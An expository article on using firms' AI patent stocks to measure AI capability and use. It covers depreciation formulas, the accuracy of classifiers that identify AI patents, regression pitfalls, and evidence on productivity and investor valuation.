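# AI patent stocks as a measure of firms' AI capability and use

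## What is a stock of AI patents, and what is it supposed to measure?

An AI patent stock is a running total of a firm's artificial intelligence (AI) patents or patent applications, with older ones counting for less than newer ones. Economists use it as a proxy for something they cannot observe directly. Usually this is the firm's AI capability, meaning its ability to develop or use AI, but sometimes it is the AI the firm actually uses. They use the stock to study how a firm's AI relates to its sales, productivity or hiring.

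Economists have counted patents for decades to track invention in general. Those who now study AI have adopted the same formulas and conventions, and they face many of the same problems.

### Patents, applications and grants

A patent is a document in which a government office gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or using a specific new device or process for a set number of years. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990), the standard survey of patents as economic data, gave the American term as 17 years; it is now usually 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must disclose how the invention works. Inventors who work for a company normally assign the right to their employer, so researchers can add up patents by firm.

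An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is the patent office's approval of it. Before the office grants a patent, an examiner checks that the invention is new and has some use. The standard is not very high. Griliches reported that of about 104,000 applications filed in the United States in 1980, the office had granted some 65,000 by the end of 1984 and another 1,400 by the end of 1988, or roughly two in three. The share granted was 35 percent in Germany and over 90 percent in France, so a grant meant different things in different countries.

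A patent application shows that a firm did some inventive work and thought the result worth the cost of filing. A grant also shows that an examiner approved the application, but it can come years later. This delay is a problem for measuring AI patents because so many of the applications are recent. A researcher who counted only granted patents in 2023 would see an apparent drop in many firms' AI inventions in 2021 and 2022, simply because the patent office had not yet decided on those applications. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, a study of Chinese firms' job advertisements, count applications for this reason, although their total then includes inventions that the office will eventually refuse to patent.

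Researchers like patent records because they are public, detailed and cover many years. Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand* that nearly all American applications become public 18 months after filing, even if the patent office is still deciding. Each application is supposed to describe the invention closely enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The records also show who owns the invention, where the inventors live and when they filed. Griliches could chart American applications and grants from 1880, whereas a survey of AI use starts only in the year it is first run. But he also warned that the apparent abundance and objectivity of patent statistics could be illusory, calling them "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity" in a desert of data.

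To count each firm's AI patents, researchers have to trace each patent's owner to its parent company, because the name on a patent may be a subsidiary's and companies merge or rename themselves. They also have to decide which patents are about AI, usually from the technical codes that patent offices assign or from the patent's text, and both methods misclassify some patents.

### How the stock is calculated

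The usual formula is

S(t) = (1 − d) S(t−1) + P(t)

Here S(t) is the firm's stock in year t, S(t−1) is its stock a year earlier, and P(t) is the number of new AI patents or applications in year t. The depreciation rate, d, is the fraction of the previous year's stock that drops out of the count each year. Economists call this calculation the perpetual inventory method and also use it for machinery, where this year's capital is last year's capital, minus wear, plus new purchases.

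A firm starts with a stock of zero and files ten AI applications a year from 2018 to 2022. At a depreciation rate of 15 percent, the first ten applications count as 8.5 in 2019, and the ten new ones bring the stock to 18.5.

| Year | New applications | Stock at d = 0.15 | Stock at d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| 2020 | 10 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| 2021 | 10 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
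| 2022 | 10 | 37.1 | 27.7 |

A plain count would give 50 in the last year. At 15 percent annual depreciation, an application from 2018 counts as 0.52 of a new one in 2022, and at 30 percent it counts as only 0.24. The choice of rate can change which of two firms looks stronger. Suppose one firm filed 40 applications in 2018 and then stopped, while another filed its first 15 in 2022. In 2022 the early firm is ahead by 20.9 to 15 if the rate is 15 percent, but behind by 9.6 to 15 if it is 30 percent.

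The stock also depends on the year in which the count starts. The firm in the table files ten applications every year, yet its stock almost quadruples. If it had been filing at that pace since long before 2018, its stock at 15 percent depreciation would have already settled at about 67 (ten divided by 0.15), and all of the growth in the table would come from setting the count to zero in 2017. Researchers can avoid this by starting the sum many years before the period they study, which long patent records allow.

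The formula also gives every application the same weight on the day of filing, although a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little. One common refinement weights each patent by how often later patents cite it. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg studied more than 4,800 American manufacturing firms in *Market Value and Patent Citations* and found that patent stocks weighted this way track firms' market value more closely than unweighted ones.

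### Where the 15 percent comes from

Chen and colleagues set d at 0.15 and cite Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg for it, but the convention is older and began with spending on research and development (R&D) rather than patents. Griliches and Mairesse (1984), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, studied 133 large American firms from 1966 to 1977 and tried to estimate how quickly past R&D stops contributing to output. They could not determine the rate from the data, so they settled on 15 percent as one of the more sensible-looking options. They wrote that they had generally chosen among their measures on the basis of "a priori considerations, external evidence, and convenience".

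The choice of depreciation rate hardly mattered in their data. When they compared firms of all kinds, 1 percent more R&D capital went with 0.059 percent more output assuming no depreciation, 0.073 percent more at a 15 percent rate and 0.079 percent more at 30 percent. Hall (2007) recounts in *Measuring the Returns to R&D* that later researchers mostly adopted the rate Griliches had settled on, and gives a reason why the choice made little difference. If a firm's R&D spending R grows at a steady rate g, its stock is roughly R / (d + g), where d is the depreciation rate. In logarithms this becomes log R − log(d + g), and the second term is a constant for each firm. Any method that compares a firm only with itself over time removes that constant, which is the only term containing the depreciation rate.

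That argument holds only if patenting grows steadily and the stock is in logarithms. AI patenting often grows unevenly, with many firms going from no applications to dozens within a few years. Chen and colleagues also use the stock itself, not its logarithm. However, they got estimates of about the same size when they repeated their analysis with rates of 20 and 30 percent, which supports their choice better than the convention does.

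The evidence for a 15 percent depreciation rate is shaky. Hall estimated that R&D depreciates at a rate near zero using firms' output, but at 20 to 40 percent using their stock market value. The closest evidence for patents themselves comes from renewal fees, which European owners had to pay every year to keep a patent in force. About half let their patents lapse within ten years. According to Griliches, economists used such decisions to estimate that the returns to patent protection fall by 10 to 20 percent a year, a range with 15 percent in the middle.

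But those figures describe what a legal right earns its owner. In a later essay in *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) objected to the whole analogy with machines because "knowledge is not like refrigerators". Knowledge does not wear out with time. It loses its private value mostly because competitors catch up or invent something better, which need not happen at a constant rate. A firm's AI capability could differ widely from the market value of its patents. A firm whose 2018 image-recognition patent is now commercially worthless may still employ the team that wrote it, and that team may have improved since. Discounting the patent in line with its market value would understate what this firm can do.

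### Invention, capability and use

The right discount depends on what the stock is meant to represent, a question economists were asking about patents before AI research took it up. In a part of his survey titled "Patents as Indicators of What?", Griliches distinguished what patent statistics actually capture from what economists would like them to measure. He described how Jacob Schmookler hoped in the early 1950s that patent counts would explain the growth of American productivity, but found that the two hardly moved together. Schmookler kept using the data, but now treated patents as a sign of how much inventive work was going on rather than a measure of what the work achieved.

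Griliches put the problem in three short equations. Let K be the economically valuable knowledge that a firm adds, which nobody can observe. Let R be its research spending, P its patents, and Z some outcome of interest, such as profit or productivity. Then

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

The letters a and b are fixed numbers, and u, v and e stand for everything else that affects each quantity, which the model treats as random. Researchers want to estimate b, the effect of knowledge on the outcome, but they have only P to use in place of K. How well P substitutes for K depends on v, the part of patenting unrelated to knowledge, such as a legal department's tendency to file.

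With AI, the outcome may also depend on something other than the firm's own knowledge. AI invention is the creation of new AI techniques or applications, whether or not anyone patents them. AI use is running AI tools in a firm's operations, whether the firm built or bought them. AI capability is the ability to do either. A firm can buy AI tools and use them without inventing anything, but the equations above have no term for what it bought.

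Four imaginary firms show that a company can hold AI patents without using AI in hiring, or the reverse. A software company patents methods for analyzing text and uses them to rank its job applicants. A camera maker holds dozens of patents in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, but its personnel staff read every application themselves. A supermarket chain has no patents and pays a vendor for software that screens thousands of applicants a month. A quarry operator neither patents AI nor uses it.

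| Firm | AI patent stock | Uses AI in hiring | Does the stock point the right way on hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | High | Yes | Yes |
| Camera maker | High | No | No |
| Supermarket chain | Zero | Yes, bought | No |
| Quarry operator | Zero | No | Yes |

The stock accurately measures patented invention at all four firms, but it correctly indicates the use of AI in hiring at only two. Its accuracy as a measure of capability is harder to judge. The camera maker could probably build a screening tool if it wanted one, so a high value has some justification. The supermarket chain had to choose its software, connect it to its personnel records and teach managers to work with it. That is a kind of capability, yet the stock gives the chain the same value as the quarry.

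Griliches gave the example of a plow that a chemical company's laboratory invents, a farm equipment maker builds, and farmers use. The patent belongs under chemicals in a study of the returns to research, under farm equipment in a study of new equipment sales, and probably under agriculture in a study of productivity. He noted that adding up patents by the firm that owns them sorts them by origin, which suits questions about how inventing firms fare but is much less useful for tracing benefits that arise elsewhere. An AI patent stock also sorts patents by origin, so a patent on screening software raises the vendor's stock but not the stocks of its thousand customers.

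The question remains open after more than three decades. Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, still describe the uses and limits of such data as a core issue. For AI, the fullest recent statement is economist Tania Babina's review of the available data on firms, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026). She argues that AI datasets measure different things and can therefore lead to different conclusions. She separates invention from use, building capability inside a firm from outsourcing, and what firms do from what investors believe they do. She also offers a framework for choosing among the measures.

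In this scheme, a patent stock records invention, mostly in-house, though a firm can also buy patents. It reflects real activity rather than investors' opinion. The supermarket chain's software contract shows the use of AI bought from another firm. A rise in the chain's share price after it announced an "AI strategy" would count as investor perception, whatever the software did.

Two studies that disagree about AI may therefore both be correct, because they measure different things. In the earlier *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021) accepted patents as a measure for firms that produce innovations, such as Google, but called measuring firms that merely use them a "big problem". They turned to résumés and job postings instead.

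Chen and colleagues explain in a footnote that counting applications keeps the focus on "AI-inventing firms rather than AI-using firms". But in their abstract they describe the results as effects of AI adoption, which most readers would take to mean use.

### What a regression does with the stock

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a patent stock with a regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best fits the data. The regression produces a coefficient, which is the average difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of the explanatory variable. If the outcome is the number of people hired per recruiter each year, a coefficient of 0.2 on the AI patent stock means that one more patent is associated with an average of 0.2 more hires per recruiter each year. The coefficient alone does not show that the patent caused the additional hires.

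Large firms, for instance, tend to have more patents and larger personnel departments. A control is an extra variable that researchers add to a regression so that it compares firms that are alike in that respect. With a control for size, the coefficient on the stock reflects differences among firms of similar size. Chen and colleagues control for assets, profitability, debt and R&D spending. Researchers can control only for what they can measure, and some things, such as good management, are hard to measure.

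Firm fixed effects deal with part of this. They give each firm its own constant in the regression, which has the same result as subtracting the firm's average from each of its yearly figures. This removes every measured or unmeasured trait of the firm that never changes, and leaves only the firm's movement around its own average.

For example, suppose one firm's stock rises from 10 to 20 patents while its hires per recruiter rise from 20 to 21. A second firm's stock rises from 100 to 110 while its hires per recruiter rise from 38 to 39. Comparing the two firms' averages gives 18 more hires for 90 more patents, or 0.2 per patent. Within each firm, ten more patents go with one more hire, or 0.1 per patent. If the second firm has always been better run, the lower figure is more credible. It may still be wrong, because fixed effects don't account for changes within a firm over time, such as a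 new chief executive who invests in AI and reforms hiring in the same year.

Fixed effects also have a serious drawback for patents. They discard all variation between firms, which made up about 90 percent of the variation in the data of Griliches and Mairesse. The remaining variation is more sensitive to measurement error. For patents and R&D spending, Griliches reported that one accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the other across firms and industries, but about 30 percent within a firm over time. A patent count is thus a fairly good guide to which firms do a lot of research but a poor guide to the year in which a firm does more of it. A regression with firm fixed effects depends on those changes within a firm.

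Some of the change in a firm's stock over time also comes from the formula. If the firm in the first table files nothing in 2023, its stock falls from 37.1 to 31.5, and the regression treats this as a loss of AI capability even if all the firm's engineers still work there.

The supermarket chain has the opposite problem. Suppose it buys its screening software in 2020 and fills vacancies faster from then on. Its patent stock is zero both before and after the purchase, so the regression can't attribute the improvement to AI. If many firms without patents buy such software in the same year, their gains look like a general trend, and the regression measures the patenting firms against that trend.

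## How accurately can AI patents be identified and counted?

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither country's patent office has an official category for AI patents. Researchers therefore define AI patents themselves, and their definitions differ widely.

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods of identifying AI patents to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. One method comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and another from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

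| Method | What counts as an AI patent | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains terms such as "neural networks" | 54,145 |
| WIPO | The patent matches a mix of keywords and classification codes | 158,652 |
| Science citations | The patent cites AI research | 178,004 |
| USPTO | A trained program recognizes AI in the text and citations | 595,047 |

Together the four methods identified about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37 percent, appeared in all four sets. In the 2010s the keyword and WIPO sets grew about three to four times as fast as the other two, so researchers using the same records could report that AI invention was speeding up or slowing down, depending on the method they chose.

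### Codes, keywords and trained classifiers

Patent offices give every application one or more classification codes, mainly to send it to an examiner with the right expertise. The American and European offices share a scheme called the Cooperative Patent Classification, in which spades and shovels, for example, have the code A01B1/02. Selecting patents by code takes little work and is easy to repeat. But the scheme sorts inventions by technical field, and AI is used in many fields. A patent on a camera that uses a neural network to spot cracked bottles may carry only codes for inspection equipment, so a search for AI codes would miss it. Searching for a broad computing code, on the other hand, brings in a lot of ordinary software.

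Patent classification codes also change. In *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse searches from a few years earlier and found that patent offices had replaced many of the codes and added new ones. Counts can therefore differ depending on whether they use the codes patents received at publication or their current codes.

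Keyword searches find AI patents in any technical field, but they miss inventions described in words that aren't on the list. A fixed list also goes out of date quickly because the names of AI methods keep changing. The searches also pick up patents that mention machine learning only in passing, as one of several ways to carry out a step. Some keywords are too broad, such as "sensor network", which is on the list Hötte and colleagues used but need not involve AI.

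Changes in how people write patents can also affect keyword counts. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* counted the technologies that each AI patent referred to and found that the average rose from around 2 in 2014 to over 3.5 by 2023. A patent with more technical terms is more likely to match a keyword list, so some of the growth in a keyword count could come from patents using more of these terms.

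Many researchers combine the two approaches. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) sets out a recent version, with codes and phrases that users can update as new kinds of AI appear. Combined searches are usually strict, so most of the patents they find do involve AI, but they miss many others. Pairolero and colleagues cite a widely used dataset from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has about 10,000 AI patents and 65,000 applications published worldwide in 2020, while the USPTO's method finds nearly 150,000 in the United States alone.

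The third approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to tell AI patents from others. It can recognize an AI patent that contains none of the listed keywords. But it depends heavily on its examples, and people can't read its rule as they can a keyword list. Classifiers also tend to label ordinary data processing as AI, since patents often describe the two in similar language.

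### The patent office's AI dataset

The best-known classifier produced the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, which the USPTO released in 2021 and which covered 13.2 million patents and published applications. Its developers divided AI into eight component technologies: machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, speech, knowledge processing (storing facts and deriving new ones), planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation (improving solutions through random variation and selection). This broad definition includes techniques much older than today's language models.

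They trained a separate model for each of the eight components. The positive examples, or "seeds", were patents that four classification systems all placed in that component. The negative examples, or "anti-seeds", were patents that had no citation links to the seeds, did not belong to the same families of related applications, and mostly carried different codes. In a manual check, about 92 percent of both groups were correct. Each model then gave every document a score between 0 and 1, and they counted a document as AI if any of its eight scores reached 0.5.

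To test the models, patent examiners who specialize in AI read 368 documents from outside the training examples. Two examiners labeled each document, and a third settled disagreements. The developers then compared these labels with the models' output. Of the documents the models flagged as AI, 40.5 percent were AI (precision), and the models flagged 37.5 percent of all the AI documents in the sample (recall).

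Fang and colleagues report that the models labeled 87.2 percent of the documents in this small test correctly. The only counts that fit all three reported percentages are 40 AI documents, of which the models found 15, and 22 other documents wrongly flagged as AI. With so few AI documents, the true recall could plausibly be from about 24 to 53 percent. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when AI documents are rare. In this test, a program that labeled every document "not AI" would have been right 89 percent of the time.

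The task is hard for people too. The examiners scored 34.8 percent for precision and 81.6 percent for recall, so they caught most of the AI, but about two-thirds of what they labeled AI was not. According to Pairolero and colleagues, one reason is that many applications describe programmable logic that receives data, transforms it and passes it on. It is often unclear when such a process becomes AI, especially in planning and control.

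### The 2023 update

Pairolero and colleagues extended the dataset to 15.4 million documents published through 2023 and rebuilt the classifier. The old version used Word2Vec, which represents each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The new one uses BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text that takes the surrounding words into account.

They also added harder training examples. The old models had been trained on few borderline cases because the anti-seeds were deliberately unlike AI. The team used active learning, in which people label the documents that a program classifies with the least certainty. Graduate students labeled 1,147 such documents. The team also added documents that the examiners had labeled for the original test, and newer AI patents from 2019 to 2023.

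The two versions differ greatly in which documents they flag as AI. Among documents published from 1976 to 2020, both flagged about 1.18 million, the new version alone flagged another 1.11 million, and the old version alone flagged 332,000. In 42 percent of the disagreements over machine learning, the scores were near opposite extremes, with one model giving at least 0.9 and the other 0.1 or less.

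The team reviewed cases where the two versions disagreed, among 1,000 documents published in 2019, to see which was right more often. In classifying documents as AI or not, the new version had a precision of 68.18 percent and a recall of 78.95 percent, compared with 50 percent and 21.05 percent for the original.

Those figures come from only 30 documents, each read by one person. The versions disagreed on all 30, and the new version was right on 19 and the old one on 11. Thirty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The results for the separate components are more convincing, since the new version had better precision and recall in all of them except AI hardware. But the review left out every document on which the versions agreed, so none of these scores describes the whole dataset. The team also regards the measured improvement as an upper bound, since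 most of the new borderline training examples came from 2018, just before the test year.

In a second, less favorable review, three people read 300 documents that only the new version had flagged and judged 39 percent of them to be AI. One reviewer accepted 59 percent of a batch and another only 20 percent, so much of the uncertainty comes from people meaning different things by AI.

### Is the newer classifier really that much better?

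Fang and colleagues trained another language model, PatentSBERTa, on the patent office's seeds and anti-seeds. They report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall, and compare these with 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the patent office's approach. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, so the large gap between them isn't a reliable measure of improvement.

| Classifier | Test documents | Precision | Recall |
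|---|---|---|---|
| Original USPTO dataset | 368 from outside the training examples | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Original USPTO dataset | 30 on which the two versions disagreed | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| 2023 update | The same 30 | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | Seeds and anti-seeds held back from training | 97.0% | 91.3% |

Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on a held-out fifth of the seeds and anti-seeds. The seeds are patents that four classification systems agreed on, and the anti-seeds are patents chosen for being far from AI. Telling these apart is much easier than judging documents drawn from the whole patent record, as the original models had to do. The 40.5 and 37.5 percent figures are also for the 2021 release, not the 2023 update.

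Classifiers perform much worse on hard documents than on easy ones. Erana and Finlayson (2024), in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*, tested several classifiers on both kinds, using the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The patent office's original design scored 0.82 on easy documents and 0.62 on hard ones. Their best design overall scored 0.91 and 0.69. They concluded that testing only on seeds and anti-seeds gives a misleading view of performance.

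Fang and colleagues write that Pairolero and colleagues do not report test results for the 2023 update, but Pairolero and colleagues do give average scores from holding back each fifth of their training data in turn. These scores allow a somewhat fairer comparison. For machine learning, they are 83.1 percent precision and 93.5 percent recall, compared with 100 and 95.8 percent for Fang and colleagues. For planning and control, they are 62.8 and 80.2 percent, compared with 97.4 and 94.9 percent. Fang and colleagues' newer classifier is still ahead, but by much less, and the patent office's test included borderline documents that the other test lacked.

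Fang and colleagues have better evidence that their classifier improves on the patent office's. They compared the patents that only their classifier flagged with those that only the patent office flagged. The first group is more closely linked by citations to the patents that both flagged and, in most components, more similar to them in vocabulary. This suggests that the new classifier is better at finding AI, but it doesn't show that 97 percent of what it flags is AI. Finding that out would require experts to label a random sample of ordinary patents.

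The same applies to China, where Fang and colleagues used the classifier they had trained on American patents. They checked the results through citations and vocabulary, not against Chinese patents labeled by hand. They count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023. IFI CLAIMS, a patent data company, counts 107,279 worldwide in 2025 in *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). The two counts are clearly based on different definitions of an AI patent.

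Several research teams are still working on how to identify AI patents. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues also found substantial limitations in the widely used methods and released another dataset.

### A correct total with the wrong firms

A classifier with poor precision and recall can still get the total number of AI patents nearly right, because the patents it wrongly flags can offset the ones it misses. If there are 100 AI patents, a classifier with 37.5 percent recall finds 37.5 of them. If those are 40.5 percent of everything it flags, it flags about 93 patents in all. About 55 of those are not AI patents, and it misses 62.5 that are.

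In general,

true AI patents × recall = flagged patents × precision

because both sides equal the number of AI patents the classifier correctly finds. Whenever precision and recall are equal, the total is exactly right, even if both are low. For a chart of national trends this may be good enough. A study of firms also needs the patents to belong to the right firms, and the false ones need not belong to the same firms as the missing ones.

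In the examiners' test, the models wrongly flagged 22 of the 328 documents that were not about AI, or 6.7 percent. At the test's error rates, an electronics company with 1,000 patents, none of them about AI, would appear to have more AI patents (about 67) than a specialist firm with 100 patents, all about AI (about 38).

The AI count is therefore partly a count of all patents. If the error rates were the same for every firm, a firm's expected AI count would be 0.308 times its true AI patents plus 0.067 times its total patents. Controlling for total patents would then remove the second part. But the error rates probably vary, since a company that patents data processing is more likely to have patents wrongly counted as AI than one that patents shovels.

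The 2023 dataset includes the raw scores, so users can also change the cutoff. A higher cutoff improves precision and lowers recall. Pairolero and colleagues estimate that a cutoff between 0.81 and 0.90, rather than the usual 0.5, would give about the right number of AI patents. They caution that the total can be right even if some patents are misclassified. A researcher who wants to know which firms do any AI work may prefer an even higher cutoff, to include fewer firms by mistake.

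### Applications, grants and missing years

Hötte et al. and Fang et al. count granted patents, while Chen et al. count applications. The patent office's dataset contains both, so researchers have to choose which to count. A published application that later becomes a patent appears as two documents, so counting every flagged document would count that invention twice. The two documents may also be labeled differently, because applicants often rewrite their claims (the part that defines what the patent covers) during examination.

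Counts for the most recent years are always incomplete. The USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, a catalog entry updated in July 2026, still gives 2023 as the last publication year covered. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so one filed in July 2022 would appear in January 2024, too late for the dataset. A count by filing year would therefore miss about half of the applications from 2022 and nearly all of those from 2023. If a firm turned to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the dataset would include almost none of its AI applications.

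The simplest solution is to end the study earlier. Comparing firms only with others in the same year also helps, because the loss affects them all. But this only partly solves the problem, because a firm that files mostly in December loses more of its 2022 applications than one that files mostly in January.

Researchers also have to decide which firm owns each patent. The USPTO publishes research files on patent owners that run through December 2025, but researchers still have to link subsidiaries such as DeepMind and Waymo to their parent company, Alphabet. Acquisitions are harder. If a researcher adds the acquired firm's old patents to the buyer's stock on the date of purchase, the stock jumps, which a regression with firm fixed effects treats as a sudden gain in AI. That makes sense if the inventors moved to the buyer, but it is misleading if they left or if the buyer mainly wanted the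 patents for protection in court. Treating the two companies as one from the start avoids the jump, but credits the buyer with AI it did not yet own.

### Citation weights and depreciation

Weighting patents by citations makes recent years even harder to measure. Hötte and colleagues warn that some of their measures decline toward the end of the period only because recently granted patents have had less time to collect citations. A firm that began patenting AI in 2021 would look weaker than one that began in 2014, even if its inventions were just as good.

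A common remedy is to divide each patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year and field. A 2014 patent with ten citations gets a weight of 2 if the average for its group is five, and so does a 2021 patent with two citations if the average for its group is one. But this gives every year the same average weight, so the adjusted figures cannot show whether AI inventions became more important after 2014.

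The evidence for the usual 15 percent depreciation rate is no firmer for AI than for other technologies. The rate matters most when researchers compare firms whose patenting has grown at different speeds. For example, one firm might have filed ten AI applications every year for decades, while another's filings have grown by 13 percent a year, the average rate in the USPTO set that Hötte and colleagues studied, and have now also reached ten. At 15 percent depreciation, the steady firm has a stock of 67 and the growing firm 40. At 30 percent, they have 33 and 26, so the growing firm's stock rises from about 61 percent of the other's to 79 percent. A high rate thus favors newcomers, and a study result that depends on the rate may reflect differences between new and established firms.

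### Many zeros and a few giants

Most firms have no AI patents, and a few have thousands. Fang and colleagues found that at the peak in the mid-2010s, the top 1 percent of patent owners held just over half of the AI patents granted in the United States in a year. Outside the information technology industry, according to *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms*, AI innovation is concentrated in a small group of firms that were already innovating actively in other technologies.

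A regression on the stock itself can depend heavily on the few firms with the most AI patents. If 999 firms have between zero and five AI patents and one has 5,000, the coefficient will mostly reflect whatever is unusual about that one firm. Researchers often use logarithms to reduce the influence of such extremes, because a logarithm measures proportional changes. Zero has no logarithm, so they use log(1 + n), where n is the number of patents.

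This looks harmless, but it decides how much a firm's first patent is worth relative to later ones.

| Change in AI patents | Change in log(1 + n) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.69 |
| 99 to 199 | 0.69 |
| 100 to 101 | 0.01 |

Adding 1 to a firm's AI patent stock before taking the logarithm treats its first patent as equal to another firm's increase from 99 to 199. Nothing in the data or in economic theory supports that. If the researcher added 0.1 instead, the first patent would raise the logarithm by 2.40, while the increase from 99 to 199 would still raise it by about 0.70. The estimate can therefore change with a constant chosen only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Changing the units has a similar effect, which is a problem for citation-weighted stocks because their scale is arbitrary.

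Classification errors make this worse. At the false alarm rate in the examiners' test, a firm with ten patents, none of them AI, has about an even chance of having at least one wrongly classified as AI. One such error raises the natural log of one plus the firm's AI patent count from 0 to 0.69, the same increase a large firm would get by going from 99 AI patents to 199.

Alternatively, a researcher can use a yes-or-no variable for whether the firm has any AI patents and a second variable for the logarithm of the stock among firms that do. The regression can then estimate separately how firms with AI patents differ from those without, and how the outcome changes as the stock grows. Patents wrongly flagged as AI can still distort the yes-or-no variable, so the researcher might require a higher classifier score, or at least two or three flagged patents, before counting a firm as an AI inventor.

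## What does a large or small stock say about a firm's own AI work?

A firm's AI patent stock would count only its patented inventions even if every AI patent were identified correctly and matched to the right firm. Some firms patent nearly everything they invent and others almost nothing, so the count could still be a poor guide to how much AI work a firm does. However, several research teams have found that firms with AI patents differ from otherwise similar firms in growth, market value and risk.

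### What changes when a firm starts patenting AI

Alderucci and colleagues linked AI patents to confidential US Census Bureau records, which cover both private and listed companies. Of roughly 6 million firms in 2018, about 90,000 had a patent of any kind and 2,600 had an AI patent. The firms with AI patents had 657 employees on average and paid about $103,000 per employee, compared with 17 employees and $40,000 for all firms.

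To avoid simply comparing big firms with small ones, the team ran an event study, which followed firms from before to after their first application for an AI patent. They matched 87 percent of these firms to a partner firm without AI patents, based on industry, state, size, age and whether the firm had more than one site.

Relative to their partners, the AI-patenting firms had 13.8 percent more employees and 16.4 percent more revenue per worker after the application than before it. The yearly estimates show that the two increases came at different times. Each figure below is the gap between the two groups, compared with the gap in the year of application.

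| Years since first AI application | Employment | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +2.3% | −16.2% |
| −1 | +3.2% | −12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +15.7% | −1.5% |
| 2 | +22.4% | +2.5% |
| 3 | +23.3% | +7.0% |
| 4 | +24.5% | +3.1% |
| 5 | +27.4% | +4.4% |

Employment rose after the application, as one would expect if AI helped these firms grow. Revenue per worker rose mostly before the application, and among the later years only the 7 percent estimate for year three is statistically distinguishable from zero. The firms may already have been using their AI before they applied for a patent on it, or firms with rising sales may have been better able to afford researchers and patent lawyers. Alderucci and colleagues caution that it is too early to treat their results as strong evidence that AI caused the gains.

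They also measured pay inequality as the ratio of earnings near the top of a firm's pay scale (the 90th percentile) to earnings near the bottom (the 10th). Among all manufacturers, this ratio rose by about 4 percent at firms that began patenting AI. The difference nearly disappeared when these firms were compared with matched partners. The increase seems to be common among large firms in certain industries, whether or not they patent AI.

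It is less clear how much of the growth is specific to AI. The team repeated its analysis of manufacturers with different sets of AI patents. Its own strict set has about 53,000 patents, while the patent office's dataset has about 290,000 at a similar level of confidence. Firms' total factor productivity, or output relative to the labor and capital they use, was 8.3 percent higher after a first patent from the strict set, but just 0.06 percent higher after a first patent that only the patent office's classifier had flagged. So the patents in the strict set do seem to have something that the others lack. However, sales per worker were still 11.7 percent higher after a patent that only the office's classifier had flagged, so some of the association probably reflects patenting in general.

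*How Artificial Intelligence Technology Affects Productivity and Employment* (2022) found a similar pattern among Taiwanese electronics firms from 2002 to 2018. AI patents were associated with higher productivity and employment, but other patents were associated with gains of about the same size. Yang's *Innovations and Firm Markups*, which also covers Taiwanese electronics firms, found, however, that AI patents raised markups, the margin between price and cost, by more than other patents did.

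Alderucci and colleagues did not match firms on earlier patenting, so they could not separate the effect of AI from that of invention in general. In a 2026 update, *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues partly addressed this by matching firms on research spending as well as size and industry. They used language models to find AI patents granted through 2024 and linked patents to about 6,000 listed firms. Productivity still rose, both when a firm first patented AI and as its stock grew. They found no apparent effect on pay inequality so far, and they have yet to finish repeating the census analysis with the new patents.

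None of these estimates measures the effect of using AI, because some of the partner firms may have bought AI tools. The event study could still show how firms change when they start to patent AI, but a manager deciding whether to buy screening software would learn little from it.

### How investors value AI patents

Another test uses share prices. The US patent office announces new grants every Tuesday, and Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated each patent's value to its owner from how the firm's share price moved in the following days. They remove the movement of the whole market, allow for random noise, and multiply what is left by the firm's total market value. If a firm receives several patents on the same day, they divide the estimate equally among the patents.

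Fang and colleagues used these estimates for American patents and made similar ones for patents held by listed Chinese firms. In both countries AI patents were worth more on average than other patents. The difference was largest in software-heavy fields such as natural language processing and smaller in hardware.

*The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms* uses the same American estimates, so it is not independent confirmation, but it does show where the premium comes from. The average AI patent in its sample was worth $17.6 million in 1982 dollars, compared with $12.2 million for the average patent of any kind, and this premium shrinks with narrower comparisons.

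| AI patents compared with other patents from the same | Premium |
|---|---|
| Industry and year | 13.7% |
| Industry, technology class and year | 6.6% |
| Firm and year | 0.4% |

Most of the premium therefore reflects which firms hold AI patents. But the 0.4 percent is probably too low, because the method divides value equally among all the patents a firm receives on the same day. If IBM receives 100 patents on a Tuesday and 20 of them are for AI, all 100 get the same estimated value, even if investors care only about the 20. The method can detect a difference within a firm only when the AI share of its patents varies from week to week.

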